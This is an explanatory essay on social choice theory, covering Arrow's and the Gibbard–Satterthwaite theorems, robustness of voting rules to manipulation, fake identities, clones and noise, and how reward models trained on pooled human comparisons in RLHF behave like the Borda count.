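# Robust Methods for Combining the Preferences and Values of a Population

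## Combining many people's preferences and what the classical theorems rule out

An aggregation rule turns the preferences of everyone in a group into one collective result, such as a winner, a ranking, a score or a division of money. Elections use such rules, as do cities that let residents vote on a budget, platforms that rank videos by their users' ratings, and companies that train AI systems on people's judgments of the systems' answers. The field that studies these rules, social choice theory, goes back to two eighteenth-century Frenchmen, Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda, who favoured different ways of counting ranked votes. It took its modern form in 1951, when the American economist Kenneth Arrow asked which conditions any voting method could meet, rather than comparing particular methods. His theorem and a related one from the 1970s about dishonest voting ruled out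 a large class of rules. Both theorems rest on assumptions, and newer designs drop one of them where a designer can reasonably do so.

### Profiles, rankings and intensities

The input to an aggregation rule is a profile, a list of preferences with one entry per person. In the classical setting, each entry ranks all the options, and the ranking is transitive, meaning that a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

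Combining preferences is fairly simple when there are only two options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes Kenneth May's 1952 proof that majority rule is then the only rule that accepts every profile (the full set of voters' preferences), treats all voters and both options equally, and responds positively to a change of votes. Problems can arise once there is a third option, as two profiles of 100 people show. In the compromise profile, two large opposing camps both rank B second. In the cyclic profile, each option loses to another by majority vote.

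| | Compromise profile | Cyclic profile |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings | 45 people: A, B, C; 35: C, B, A; 20: B, C, A | 40 people: A, B, C; 35: B, C, A; 25: C, A, B |
| First places | A 45, C 35, B 20 | A 40, B 35, C 25 |
| Pairwise margins | B over A 0.10; B over C 0.30; C over A 0.10 | A over B 0.30; B over C 0.50; C over A 0.20 |
| Borda scores | B 120, A 90, C 90 | B 110, A 105, C 85 |

Plurality, the rule used in most everyday elections, counts only first places. In the compromise profile it elects A, although 55 of the 100 people rank A last. Condorcet's method compares the options two at a time. The pairwise margin of X over Y is the share of people who prefer X to Y minus the share who prefer Y to X. An option that wins all its comparisons is a Condorcet winner. B is the Condorcet winner here, since it beats A by 55 to 45 and C by 65 to 35. Borda's method gives an option one point each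 time a voter ranks it above another option. B gets 45 points from the first camp, 35 from the second and 40 from its own supporters, for a total of 120, while A and C get 90 each.

The cyclic profile has no Condorcet winner. A beats B by 65 to 35, B beats C by 75 to 25, and C beats A by 60 to 40. This pattern is called a Condorcet cycle, in which the majority preference is inconsistent even though every individual ranking is consistent. Whichever option wins, a majority prefers another. The Borda count still selects B, even though 65 of the 100 people prefer A to B.

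Rankings also leave out how much people care. Suppose everyone in the compromise profile values their favourite option at 1 and their least favourite at 0, and B's supporters value C at 0.1. If the two large camps value B at 0.9, the total value of B is 92, against 45 for A and 37 for C. If they value B at only 0.1, B's total falls to 28 and A has the highest total. The rankings are identical in both cases, so a rule that uses only rankings must return the same answer for both.

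Arrow used only people's rankings and saw no loss in leaving out how strongly they value things. He thought that utilities, the numbers that measure this strength, have no common scale across people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) quotes his remark that adding one person's utility to another's "seems to make no sense".

### Arrow's theorem

Arrow considered rules that turn a profile of rankings, ties allowed, into one collective ranking. His theorem, in its now standard form, is that with at least two people (finitely many) and at least three options, no rule satisfies all five of these conditions:

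- Universal domain: the rule returns a result for every possible profile of rankings.
- Ordering: the result is always a complete and transitive ranking, perhaps with ties.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers X to Y, the collective ranking places X above Y.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if every person orders X and Y the same way in two profiles, the collective order of X and Y is the same in both.
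- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences always become the collective ones, whatever everyone else prefers.

The proof uses the same pattern as the cyclic profile. A group is decisive if its members' shared preference always prevails. Suppose that the 40 people who rank A, B, C and the 35 who rank B, C, A are together decisive. All 75 rank B above C, so the collective ranking does too. If the collective ranking also puts A above C, the 40 have prevailed alone, because nobody else ranks A above C. If it does not, C is at least level with A. Since B is above C, B is then also above A, and the 35 have prevailed alone, because nobody else ranks B above A.

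Either way, a smaller group has won on one pair against everyone else, and by independence it wins in every profile with the same split on that pair. Suppose the group wins on X over Y, and its members rank X, Y, Z in that order while everyone else puts Y above both X and Z. The social ranking puts X above Y because the group wins that pair, and Y above Z by weak Pareto. It must therefore put X above Z, however the others order those two. Repeating such steps makes the group decisive on every pair. So any decisive group of two or more contains a smaller decisive group. The whole population is decisive by weak Pareto, so repeated splitting ends with one decisive person, who is a dictator.

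Each condition is necessary for the result, since dropping any one of them makes some rule possible. Dropping non-dictatorship allows a rule that copies one person's ranking, and dropping weak Pareto allows one that returns a fixed ranking whatever people prefer, but neither rule is of much use. Without ordering, pairwise majority voting meets the other four conditions but can produce cycles. Livson and Prokopenko (2025) showed in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* that Arrow's other conditions together force a cycle through all the available options, which leaves no overall ranking. A milder relaxation requires only strict preference, and not ties, to be transitive, but it helps little. Allan Gibbard showed in 1969 that it allows only oligarchies, in which each member of a fixed group holds a veto.

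That leaves independence and universal domain. Independence rules out methods such as the Borda count. In the cyclic profile, B leads A by 110 points to 105. If six of the 40 people who rank A, B, C switch to A, C, B, then B drops to 104 points and A wins, even though nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

The political scientist William Riker took Arrow's theorem to show that government by the will of the people is incoherent, while the economist Amartya Sen concluded that rankings carry too little information for good collective choices. Sen's reading fits the mathematics better, because the theorem proves that every rule of this type fails on some profile but not how often. If all profiles were equally likely, cycles would become common as the numbers of people and options grow, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites several analyses in which even small systematic departures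 from that assumption make cycles much rarer.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Arrow took preferences as given, but in practice people report them and may do so falsely. A rule is manipulable if, in at least one profile, one person can get an outcome they truly prefer by submitting a false ranking while everyone else's ballots stay fixed. A rule with no such profile is strategyproof.

Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that almost no voting rule is strategyproof. As Gibbard (1977) states the result in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, any rule that selects a single option from ranked ballots without using chance is manipulable, dictatorial, or limited to at most two possible outcomes.

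The Borda count can be manipulated. If five of A's 40 supporters in the earlier cyclic profile sincerely rank A, C, B instead, A and B tie at 105 points. If the tie-break favours B, any one of the other 35 supporters can make A win by 105 to 104 by moving B from second place to last. Borda knew of this weakness and is said to have replied indignantly that he had intended his scheme for honest people.

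Plurality can be manipulated in a different way. In the compromise profile, A wins with 45 first places. If 26 of C's 35 supporters vote for B instead, B wins by 46 to 45, an outcome they all prefer. Keith Dowding and Martin van Hees have argued that it is not objectionable to vote for a compromise one really does prefer to the likely winner, but that it is objectionable to bury a rival at the bottom of a ballot. The distinction matters for judging a rule because the theorem counts both as manipulation.

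This theorem also depends on each of its assumptions. With only two possible outcomes, majority voting is strategyproof, because a false vote can only help the option the voter likes less. Dictatorship is strategyproof too, because the dictator has no reason to lie and nobody else has any influence. The remaining assumptions are that any ranking may occur, that exactly one option wins, and that chance plays no part. The result does not depend much on voters submitting rankings. Gibbard's 1973 proof covers voting schemes in general, including those whose ballots are grades or numbers, so a richer ballot can avoid Arrow's theorem without removing the incentive to misreport.

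### Openings in the theorems

The oldest way around the impossibility theorems is to restrict the preferences people may have. A profile is single-peaked if the options can be placed on a line so that each person has a favourite and likes the other options less the further they lie from it on either side. Preferences over tax rates are the usual example. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that with an odd number of voters such a profile never produces a majority cycle, and that the median voter's favourite is the Condorcet winner. The compromise profile is single-peaked on the line A–B–C. When its voters are sorted by their favourites along this line, the 50th and 51st both favour B, so B wins even though the number of voters is even. The cyclic profile is not single-peaked on any line, because the middle option would have to be nobody's last choice, and in that profile each option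 is somebody's last choice.

On single-peaked profiles the median rule is also strategyproof. A voter to the left of the median can move it only by claiming a favourite to its right, which pushes the result further away. *Social Choice Theory* reports some evidence that group discussion brings preferences closer to single-peaked, based on deliberative polls that record participants' preferences before and after they talk. Relying on this restriction still means assuming that people's preferences will fit it, and a city budget with dozens of unrelated projects has no obvious line along which to order the options. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) applies the same kind of restriction to benchmarks that rank AI models by several criteria.

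A rule may also return a set of winners. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem then no longer applies as stated. In the extreme case, a rule that always declares every option a winner gives nobody a reason to lie. Gibbard objected that if the group must adopt one option, someone has to break the tie, and the tie-break is part of the rule. Returning a set can therefore offer a real way around the theorem when the group can carry out several options together, as with the members of a committee or the projects in a budget.

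If chance breaks the tie, the outcome is a lottery, and Gibbard's 1977 paper examined which lottery rules are strategyproof. One such rule draws a single ballot at random and adopts its first choice, which in the compromise profile gives A a 45% chance, C 35% and B 20%. Another draws two options at random and holds a majority vote between them. In the compromise profile this gives B a two-thirds chance, C one third and A none, while in the cyclic profile each option gets one third. Gibbard proved that every strategyproof lottery rule for ballots without ties is a random mixture of schemes in which either one person alone has influence or only two fixed options can win. If the rule must also give no chance to an option that everyone ranks below some particular other option, only random dictatorships, like the first method, remain. He thought all such mixtures "grossly defective" for community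 decisions. Lotteries are still attractive for resolving majority cycles without arbitrarily favouring any option, as maximal lotteries do.

Other researchers keep Arrow's framework and weaken one of its conditions, usually independence. The Stanford textbook chapter *Aggregation* presents a version under which the collective choice between two options may depend on how many other options each person ranks between them, as well as on their order. The Borda count satisfies this weaker condition, along with universal domain, Pareto and non-dictatorship. The six voters who moved B below C put C between A and B, so the reversal no longer counts as a violation. The gap between two options in a person's ranking serves as a measure of intensity, but a crude one, because it depends on which other options are listed. Anyone who can add options could therefore manipulate the result.

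Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, use an example from David Pearce to argue that independence discards relevant information. Four of five children would receive 1,001 toys under option x and 1,000 under y; the fifth has a fatal illness that only y would cure. If we count only how the children rank x against y, x wins four to one. To see what is wrong with that result, we need to know how they would rank other outcomes, such as their own deaths, but independence forbids using that information.

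Peitler and Schlag identify another condition that Arrow assumed without stating, menu independence, which says that removing an option from those on offer must not change the collective order of the rest. They slightly weaken either this condition or independence. The weakened form of menu independence requires the order to stay the same only if each person is indifferent between the removed option and some lottery over the remaining ones. Combined with full rationality over lotteries, equal treatment of persons and a stronger Pareto condition, each change leaves exactly one rule (given at least 2n + 4 conceivable options for n people). The rule rescales each person's utilities so that the worst option counts 0 and the best counts 1, then adds them up. The worst and best are taken from the options on offer if menu independence is weakened, and from all conceivable options if independence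 is weakened. The totals of 92 and 28 for B in the compromise profile are sums of utilities scaled by the options on offer.

Such a sum requires measures of how intense people's preferences are, but measurement alone is not enough. Sen proved that Arrow's impossibility still holds with precisely measured utilities if one person's utility cannot be compared with another's. If they can be compared, a rule can avoid the impossibility by adding utilities or by ranking options according to the position of the worst-off person. Grades are a less demanding input. If voters grade each option from "excellent" to "terrible" and the number of voters is odd, ordering the options by their median grade satisfies the graded versions of all Arrow's conditions. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki, who developed the idea, showed that the median also resists exaggeration, since a voter whose grade is already above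 the median cannot raise the median by grading higher. This protects each option's grade, but voters who care about which option comes first may still gain by exaggerating. Voters must also share an understanding of what the grades mean. If one person's "good" is another's "acceptable", grades contain no more information than rankings, and a close relative of Arrow's impossibility applies.

Many systems never ask for intensities and infer them from choices, on the assumption that people choose less consistently between options they value almost equally. The standard form of this assumption is the Bradley–Terry model. In the version that Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, use, a person with utilities u(x) and u(y) prefers x to y with probability

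1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y)))).

The parameter β sets how sharply the probability rises with the gap in scores. A gap of 1 gives a 73% chance of preferring x when β is 1, and more than 99% when β is 5. Equal scores always give 50%. AI developers fit such models to people's comparisons of two answers, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats every such training objective as an implicit voting rule.

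If one person made the same comparison many times, we could infer the difference in utility between the two options from how often they chose each one. Repeating this for every pair would recover their utilities up to a constant. But Gölz and colleagues stress that pooled comparisons come from people with different utilities, and a person may supply only one. An even split between x and y can come from 100 people who hardly care, or from two groups of 50 who care a great deal and want opposite things.

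## What it means for an aggregation rule to be robust

An aggregation rule is robust to a disturbance if the disturbance cannot move the result far from the one people's true preferences would have produced. The classical theorems cover few of the disturbances that occur in practice. One person may open fifty accounts, a party may run two similar candidates, and the people who answer a survey may differ from those whom the decision affects. The eight tests below cover the main cases. Some of these tests conflict, so calling a rule robust means little without specifying the disturbance.

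### Strategic reports

A rule is robust to strategic voting if it is strategyproof, meaning that voters can't gain by misreporting their preferences. The Borda count is not strategyproof. With three options, it gives two points to each voter's first choice and one to their second. Suppose that 51 people rank A, B, C and 49 rank B, A, C. A wins by 151 points to 149. If the 49 report B, C, A instead, B wins by 149 to 102. A's supporters can retaliate by reporting A, C, B. A then wins again, but with only 102 points to 100 for C, which all 100 people actually rank last.

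A single false ballot would not have helped the 49 voters, because A would still have led by 150 to 149. At least three of them would have had to vote falsely to put B ahead. Strategyproofness only covers manipulation by one person at a time, so it is a weaker guarantee than resistance to manipulation by groups.

People can exaggerate the numbers they report. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) describe an evaluator who thinks an AI system's answer deserves a 3 out of 10, while two others give it a 6. If all three report honestly, the mean is 5. The first evaluator can lower it to 4, closer to their own rating, by reporting 0. The median is 6 whether they report 3 or 0. The median is strategyproof here, as it is on single-peaked profiles, if each person wants only to bring the result closer to their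 own rating.

The median also resists extreme values entered by mistake. The reports 1, 2, 3, 8 and 10 have a mean of 4.8 and a median of 3. If a typing error turns the 10 into 100, the mean rises to 22.8 and the median stays at 3. A single report can move the mean by any amount, but moving the median without limit requires control of about half the reports. The median can still jump, however. If the 1 becomes 100 instead, the median goes from 3 to 8 because no report lies between them. Lipschitz resilience, the formal condition behind the video-rating platform Tournesol, rules out such jumps by limiting how far any one contributor can move a score.

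### False identities and coordinated groups

A rule is false-name-proof if nobody gains by voting under several names. Majority voting fails this test, since one person with three accounts can outvote two others. Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, prove that more sophisticated rules fail too. They consider only the simplest attack, in which a voter submits exact copies of an honest ballot. They also require participation, meaning that nobody does better by abstaining than by voting.

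Suppose a voter submits an extra copy of their ballot. False-name-proofness means that the voter cannot prefer the new result to the old one. If the extra ballot instead came from a second voter with the same preferences, participation means that this voter cannot prefer the old result to the new one. If nobody's ranking contains ties, the two results must therefore be identical. The rule can depend on which rankings people submitted, but not on how many people submitted each. A 51 to 49 vote must end the same way as a 1 to 1 vote, and no rule that treats both options equally can pick a winner in a 1 to 1 vote without using chance.

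Allowing rules to use chance does not help much. Bonifacio and Fioravanti also report a 2008 result by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, who used a stricter version of the test. The only rules that pass it either choose an option at random, or draw two options at random and adopt the one that all voters prefer, tossing a coin if voters disagree. Under such a rule, a 99-to-1 vote has the same effect as a 1-to-1 tie.

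Any system that counts votes must keep false accounts out or limit the harm they do. In *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation*, Meir, Shapiro and colleagues (2020) limit the harm by giving the status quo an advantage. In one of their examples, three honest voters want to keep things as they are, but two of them abstain, and two fake voters pass a new proposal by two votes to one. Adding two virtual votes for the status quo would defeat it by three to two. This advantage also makes change harder for everyone. If a proposal needed more than 90% of the vote and the two fake voters opposed it, honest voters would need 19 votes to pass it.

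When everyone votes, this defence breaks down once one-third of the voters are fake, the figure that *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017) reports from work by Shahaf and colleagues. Suppose 20 of 100 voters are fake. A proposal backed by all of them and half of the 80 honest voters gets 60 votes, so the threshold must be above 60, which the honest voters can still meet on their own. If 40 are fake, the same calculation puts the threshold above 70, which the 60 honest voters cannot meet.

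Identity checks do not stop real people from coordinating their votes. Fifty people who agree to vote the same way may be a cartel or a residents' association, and their ballots would look the same in either case. Automation also makes coordination easier to fake. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) argues that swarms of AI agents make sophisticated manipulation cheaper and more effective. That weakens any defence that relies on many convincing accounts being expensive to run.

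### Clones

Two options are exact clones if every voter ranks them next to each other. A rule is independent of clones if adding or removing a clone can change only which of the clones wins.

Plurality fails because clones split their supporters' votes. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the 1934 election for governor of Oregon. Peter Zimmerman, who had narrowly lost the Republican primary, ran as an independent and got 95,519 votes, while the Republican nominee, Joe Dunne, got 86,923. The Democrat Charles Martin won with 116,677, although the two Republicans together had nearly 60% of the vote.

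Under the Borda count, a clone can help the option it resembles. *Characterizing the Plurality Rule via Clone Invariance* (Goto, 2026) gives an example with five voters. Two prefer X to Y and three prefer Y to X, so Y wins. If someone adds X′, which every voter ranks immediately below X, then X beats Y by 7 points to 6. Reward models fitted to pooled comparisons can have the same weakness, since some standard training methods amount to a Borda count. People also add clones on purpose. Nicolaus Tideman, who introduced the test in 1987, recalled winning a grade-school election after nominating his opponent's best friend.

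A few rules are independent of exact clones, including instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes. But exact clones are rare in large elections. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) found none in 1,070 sets of ballots from local Scottish elections, although candidates from the same party were often close to being clones.

With near-clones, every rule that follows the majority between two options fails the full test. Delemazure's proof uses a profile like this one: 50 people rank A > B > C, 50 rank C > B > A, and one ranks A > C > B. Everyone ranks B next to C, and all but one person rank A next to B.

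- If A wins, removing A should hand victory to its near-clone B, but C beats B by 51 to 50.
- If B wins, removing B should hand victory to C, but A beats C by 51 to 50.
- If C wins, removing C should hand victory to B, but A beats B by 51 to 50.

The results are better in practice. In Delemazure's data, the closer two candidates were to being exact clones, the less often removing one of them changed the outcome, especially under rules that pass the test for exact clones.

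### Noise and missing data

People hurry, misread questions and change their minds, and some of their answers get lost. A rule is robust to such errors and gaps if small ones rarely change its result. In *A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of the Robustness of (Real-World) Election Winners*, Boehmer, Bredereck and colleagues (2022) randomly altered each ballot, usually by only a few swaps of neighbouring options, and recorded how often the original winner still won. Of the five rules they tested in simulated elections, Copeland's rule, which scores an option by its pairwise wins minus its pairwise losses, produced the most robust winners, Borda came second and plurality came last. Some real results were very fragile. When they treated Formula 1 seasons as elections, an average of five random swaps across a season was sometimes enough to give the original winner a 22% chance of losing.

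Missing data can matter just as much. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models by users' votes between pairs of answers. Dropping two well-chosen votes out of 57,477 changed which model came first. In another set of only 3,355 votes, 92 had to be dropped to change the leader. A ranking based on many votes can therefore still be fragile, because the leader may be barely ahead of the runner-up.

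### A changed mix of people

Even accurate reports can mislead if the people who give them don't represent the population. Meir and colleagues cite a participatory budgeting programme in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in which only 7.5% of about 64,000 eligible voters took part. A rule is robust in this sense if its result stays close to the one it would give for the whole population, even when the mix of respondents shifts.

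Suppose 60% of a population would rate a plan 8 and the other 40% would rate it 3. The mean is 6 and the median is 8. If a survey draws 45% of its answers from the first group and 55% from the second, the mean falls to 5.25, but the median falls to 3. The median is robust to outliers but sensitive to an unrepresentative sample here, because it depends entirely on which group is in the majority.

Weighting the answers to match the population corrects the error, provided the survey records the differences that matter. Conitzer and colleagues propose a version of this for training AI systems. A model learns to predict ratings from the raters' characteristics, then simulates the ratings of a representative sample of everyone the system affects. If the population itself changes, for instance because a service enters a new country, the result should change with it.

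### Lost intensity and distortion

Suppose 51 people value A at 0.51 and B at 0.49, while 49 people value A at 0 and B at 1. Majority rule picks A, which has a total utility of 26.01, about a third of B's 73.99.

In 2006 Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced distortion to measure this kind of loss. In any one case, the loss is measured by the average utility of the best option divided by the average utility of the option the rule picks. Here the ratio is 2.84. The rule's distortion is the largest value this ratio can take, over all possible ballots and all the utilities that could have produced them. A distortion of 1 would mean the rule always picks the best option.

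*Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) shows that the ratio can come arbitrarily close to 3 when voters divide evenly between two options. It cannot exceed 3 under majority rule if each person's utilities sum to 1. At least half the voters prefer the winner and so value it at 1/2 or more, which makes its average utility at least 1/4 and the loser's at most 3/4. Without some limit on utilities, one person could value an option at a million, and no rule could guarantee a bound on the ratio. The limit is also a moral judgment, since it gives everyone's preferences the same total weight.

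With more options the losses can be larger, and for the Borda count they have no upper bound. Suppose three voters rank four options as A > B > C > D, C > B > D > A, and D > B > A > C. B wins with 6 points to 4 for each of the others, although it is nobody's favourite. If each voter values only their favourite, the Borda count picks an option worth nothing to anyone.

### Exclusion of minorities

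A group can lose out even when everyone cares equally. Suppose a city can afford five of ten equally expensive projects. Sixty residents support one set of five, and 40 support the other five. If the city funds the projects with the most votes, it funds all five that the 60 support and none that the 40 support. Proportionality requires that a group with a shared preference control a share of the outcome that matches its size, which here means three projects for the majority and two for the minority.

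Distortion does not measure this failure. If each project is worth 1 to every supporter, funding the majority's five projects gives a total utility of 300, compared with 260 for the proportional split. A rule that maximises average utility would therefore exclude the minority every time.

Proportionality is easiest to apply to things that can be divided, such as budgets and committee seats. When a group must make a single decision, one alternative is to divide the group. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to diners who disagree about a restaurant and go to different ones, and suggest that different populations might likewise have different AI systems. They caution that this may separate people needlessly and that systems with different goals may conflict.

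### Control over who is counted and which options are listed

All the tests so far take the list of people and the list of options as given. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, criticizes the proposal that AI systems should follow a society's aggregate values, arguing that someone can manipulate those values before any rule is applied to them. The aggregate depends on standing (who counts), measurement (how the system finds out what they value) and aggregation. Society's values cannot settle these choices, because there is no aggregate until someone has made them. The system's designers must make them, and can do so with a particular result in mind.

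Designers can count only their allies' preferences. They can ask loaded questions, leave unwelcome answers off the form, or group people to favor one outcome, as in gerrymandering. These choices don't have to look suspicious, because there are usually several ethically defensible options. A designer can work out which one gives the desired result and then defend it on principle.

Other people can interfere with the result once the design is fixed. In Baum's most extreme example, a system follows the values of everyone alive, so an actor kills everyone who holds rival values and only people who agree are left. He also imagines one country building a powerful AI system that gives standing to all living humans, while a second country invests in weapons. The second country kills the first country's people, and its own values prevail. His milder examples include telling rivals the wrong day to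 vote and forcing them to assimilate. If AI systems had standing, someone could mass-produce them to dominate the result, and each copy would be a legitimate member under the rules.

Baum counts as manipulation any action that alters the aggregate to suit the person taking it, which includes campaigning for women's suffrage and teaching ethics. The aim therefore cannot be to prevent all influence, and a society needs a standard for telling good influence from bad. Baum argues that this standard cannot come from the aggregate. He suggests giving social choice a limited role alongside some other ethical framework, though he accepts that designers can manipulate those frameworks too. His extreme cases are thought experiments, but voter suppression and gerrymandering have really happened. His central point is hard to avoid, because a rule uses only the profile, which contains no information about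 the people left out of it. Protection has to come from outside the rule, for instance from membership criteria that people settle before they know whom those criteria will favour.

Choosing the list of options gives an organiser similar power. In the compromise profile from the previous section, B beats both rivals in pairwise votes. If the organiser leaves B off the ballot, C beats A by 55 to 45.

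Even the order in which options appear can matter. Ghasemi, Seddighin and Seddighin (2026), in *Distortion in Online Voting*, study a committee that sees candidates one at a time. It must either keep its current choice or switch to the new candidate, and it cannot return to a candidate it has rejected. With 64 voters and eight candidates, an adversary can begin with two candidates who have 32 first places each. Each newcomer then takes half of the current choice's first places and comes last with everyone else. Whether the committee keeps its choice or switches, its chosen candidate has half as many first places as before. The committee ends with a candidate whom at most one voter ranks first, even though it rejected one whom 32 voters still rank first.

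### Worst cases, average cases and adversaries

Robustness tests vary in how demanding they are. Worst-case robustness, which distortion measures, is a guarantee that holds for every possible input of some kind, however unlikely. Average-case robustness assumes that disturbances follow some probability distribution, as in the random swaps that Boehmer and colleagues use. Adversarial robustness assumes that an opponent chooses the disturbance, within limits such as a budget or a maximum number of accounts.

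Boehmer and colleagues describe two plurality elections that show how the first two differ. Candidate A beats B by 50 first places to 49 in both. In the first election, A's supporters rank B second and B's supporters rank A last. In the second, A's supporters rank B last and B's supporters rank A second. One changed ballot can make A lose either election, so they are equally close by a worst-case measure. But a voter is much more likely to swap their first and second choices by mistake than to move their last choice to the top. Random errors are therefore far more likely to make A lose the first election than the second.

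Worst-case results can be too pessimistic to guide a choice between rules. *Beyond the worst case* (2023) points out that distortion is inherently high and may not explain why some rules succeed in practice. *The Distortion of Binomial Voting Defies Expectation* (2023) studies expected distortion instead and looks for rules that do well when the distribution of people's utilities is unknown.

However, robustness on average gives little protection against an opponent. Losing two random votes from Chatbot Arena would probably not change the result, but someone able to suppress two votes would choose two that did change it. An opponent still needs a motive and enough information. The 49 voters who buried A, for example, had to know that A was B's main rival. Conitzer and colleagues note that people have less incentive to misreport when they know little about others' preferences, but warn that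 a designer often cannot guarantee this.

### Where the tests conflict

Resisting outliers conflicts with giving weight to an intense minority. In the earlier example with reports of 1, 2, 3, 8 and 100, a good rule should disregard the 100 if it is a mistake or a lie, but give it a lot of weight if it comes from an honest person with far more at stake than the others. Because the reports are the same in both cases, the rule must return the same answer, which will be wrong in one of them.

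The conflict is sharper with groups. Suppose 51 people rate a new airport at +1 and 49 rate it at −10. The mean is −4.39 and the median is +1. The median would still be +1 if the 49 reported −1,000. This protects the result from 49 liars, but it also means 49 honest people cannot affect it, however badly the airport would hurt them. In general, a rule that can disregard more attackers can also disregard a larger honest minority.

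A designer can soften this conflict but not remove it. A fixed scale from 0 to 10 limits the damage from exaggeration, but it also limits how much weight real suffering can receive. Charging people for strong claims, as quadratic voting does, discourages exaggeration, but a charge in money deters rich people less.

Measuring intensity also conflicts with independence of clones. The Borda count measures intensity crudely, by the gap between two options in a ranking, and this allowed X′ to change the winner in Goto's example. Defences against false identities involve a similar trade-off. A rule that gives similar ballots less weight will weaken some fake accounts, but also a large group of people who honestly agree.

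## Reward models trained on pooled human comparisons

Companies that develop AI chatbots aggregate preferences on a large scale, although they rarely describe it as voting. Their standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), collects people's choices between pairs of answers, pools them into one score per answer, and trains the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. The pooling step is an aggregation rule, and in an idealised version of RLHF it is the Borda count, which favours compromises and can give a different result when near-identical answers (clones) are added. Practical reward models can also rank one answer below another even when everyone prefers the first.

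### The human-feedback pipeline

RLHF starts with a language model that can already write fluently and follow instructions. The model generates several responses to a prompt, and human annotators compare two at a time and choose the one they prefer. Developers then fit a reward model, which gives each response a numerical score, so that the differences between scores best predict the annotators' choices under the Bradley–Terry model. Finally, they adjust the language model's policy, the probability with which it gives each response, to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the new policy close to the original one.

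Small differences in reward can have large effects at this last stage. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for the ideal result: each response's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(k·r), where r is its reward and k grows as the penalty weakens. Suppose three responses start out equally likely, and one has a reward 0.405 higher than the other two. Its probability rises from 33% to 43% if k is 1, and to 97% if k is 10.

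Pooling annotators' choices averages out mistakes when annotators share the same values and differ only through carelessness. But annotators often disagree because they want different things, and pooling then determines whose preferences prevail. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input. Examples include the annotator's identity and the instruction the annotator received, since some developers ask one group to pick the more helpful response and another to pick the less harmful one, then merge the data.

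### Why the fitted rewards follow the Borda count

Consider one prompt with a fixed list of responses. Suppose that every pair receives equally many comparisons, and enough of them to reveal P(x, y), the true share of people who prefer x to y. Suppose also that the reward model can give each response any score. For each pair, the fit incurs a loss of

−P(x, y) log σ(r(x) − r(y)) − P(y, x) log σ(r(y) − r(x)),

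where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the Bradley–Terry probability with β set to 1. The derivative of this loss with respect to r(x) is σ(r(x) − r(y)) − P(x, y), the predicted share minus the actual share. When the total loss is at its minimum, these differences add up to zero for each response x, so

Σ P(x, y) = Σ σ(r(x) − r(y)).

Both sums run over all responses y, counting the comparison of x with itself as one half. The left side is x's Borda score divided by the number of people, plus one half. The right side is the same increasing function of r(x) for every response, so a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward.

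In the compromise profile (45 people rank A, B, C; 35 rank C, B, A; 20 rank B, C, A), the fit gives A and C equal rewards and puts B 0.405 above them. It predicts that 60% of people prefer B to A and 60% prefer B to C, but the actual shares are 55% and 65%. The predicted shares and the actual shares both add up to 120, which is B's Borda score.

Halpern and colleagues trace the key equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved the equivalence for RLHF with hidden context. Real training data are much sparser than the proof assumes. The score also depends on the list of responses, because it measures how often a response would beat a randomly drawn competitor. The competitors are usually whatever a language model generated.

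Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before they fit the reward model. This replaces every share P(x, y) with 1 or 0, so the sum on the left counts the majority contests that x wins, which gives the Copeland rule. A small penalty on large rewards keeps the fit finite and leaves the order unchanged. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example where the two methods disagree. Two people rank three colours in the order red, green, blue, and three people rank them in the order blue, red, green. The Borda scores are 7 for red, 6 for blue and 2 for green, so the pooled fit ranks red first. Majority labels put blue first because it beats each of the others by three votes to two.

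Collecting only one label per pair also makes every share in the data 0 or 1. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports a proof by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF selects the Condorcet winner if a single evaluator labels each comparison. But a single label can easily contradict the majority. In the compromise profile, a randomly chosen person has a 45% chance of preferring A to B.

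### Broad acceptability and blandness

The argument for the Borda count is that it rewards broad support. Halpern and colleagues explain that a response does well if most people find it acceptable against most alternatives, and badly if it divides people. In the compromise profile, B gets the highest reward even though only 20 people rank it first, because nobody ranks it last. A company that gives millions of people the same chatbot has good reason to want responses with broad support.

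Critics reply that the same property favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* suggests that this may partly explain why chatbots can feel like "the safe average", along with any deliberate safety training. Policy training can make this worse by concentrating probability on a few high-reward responses.

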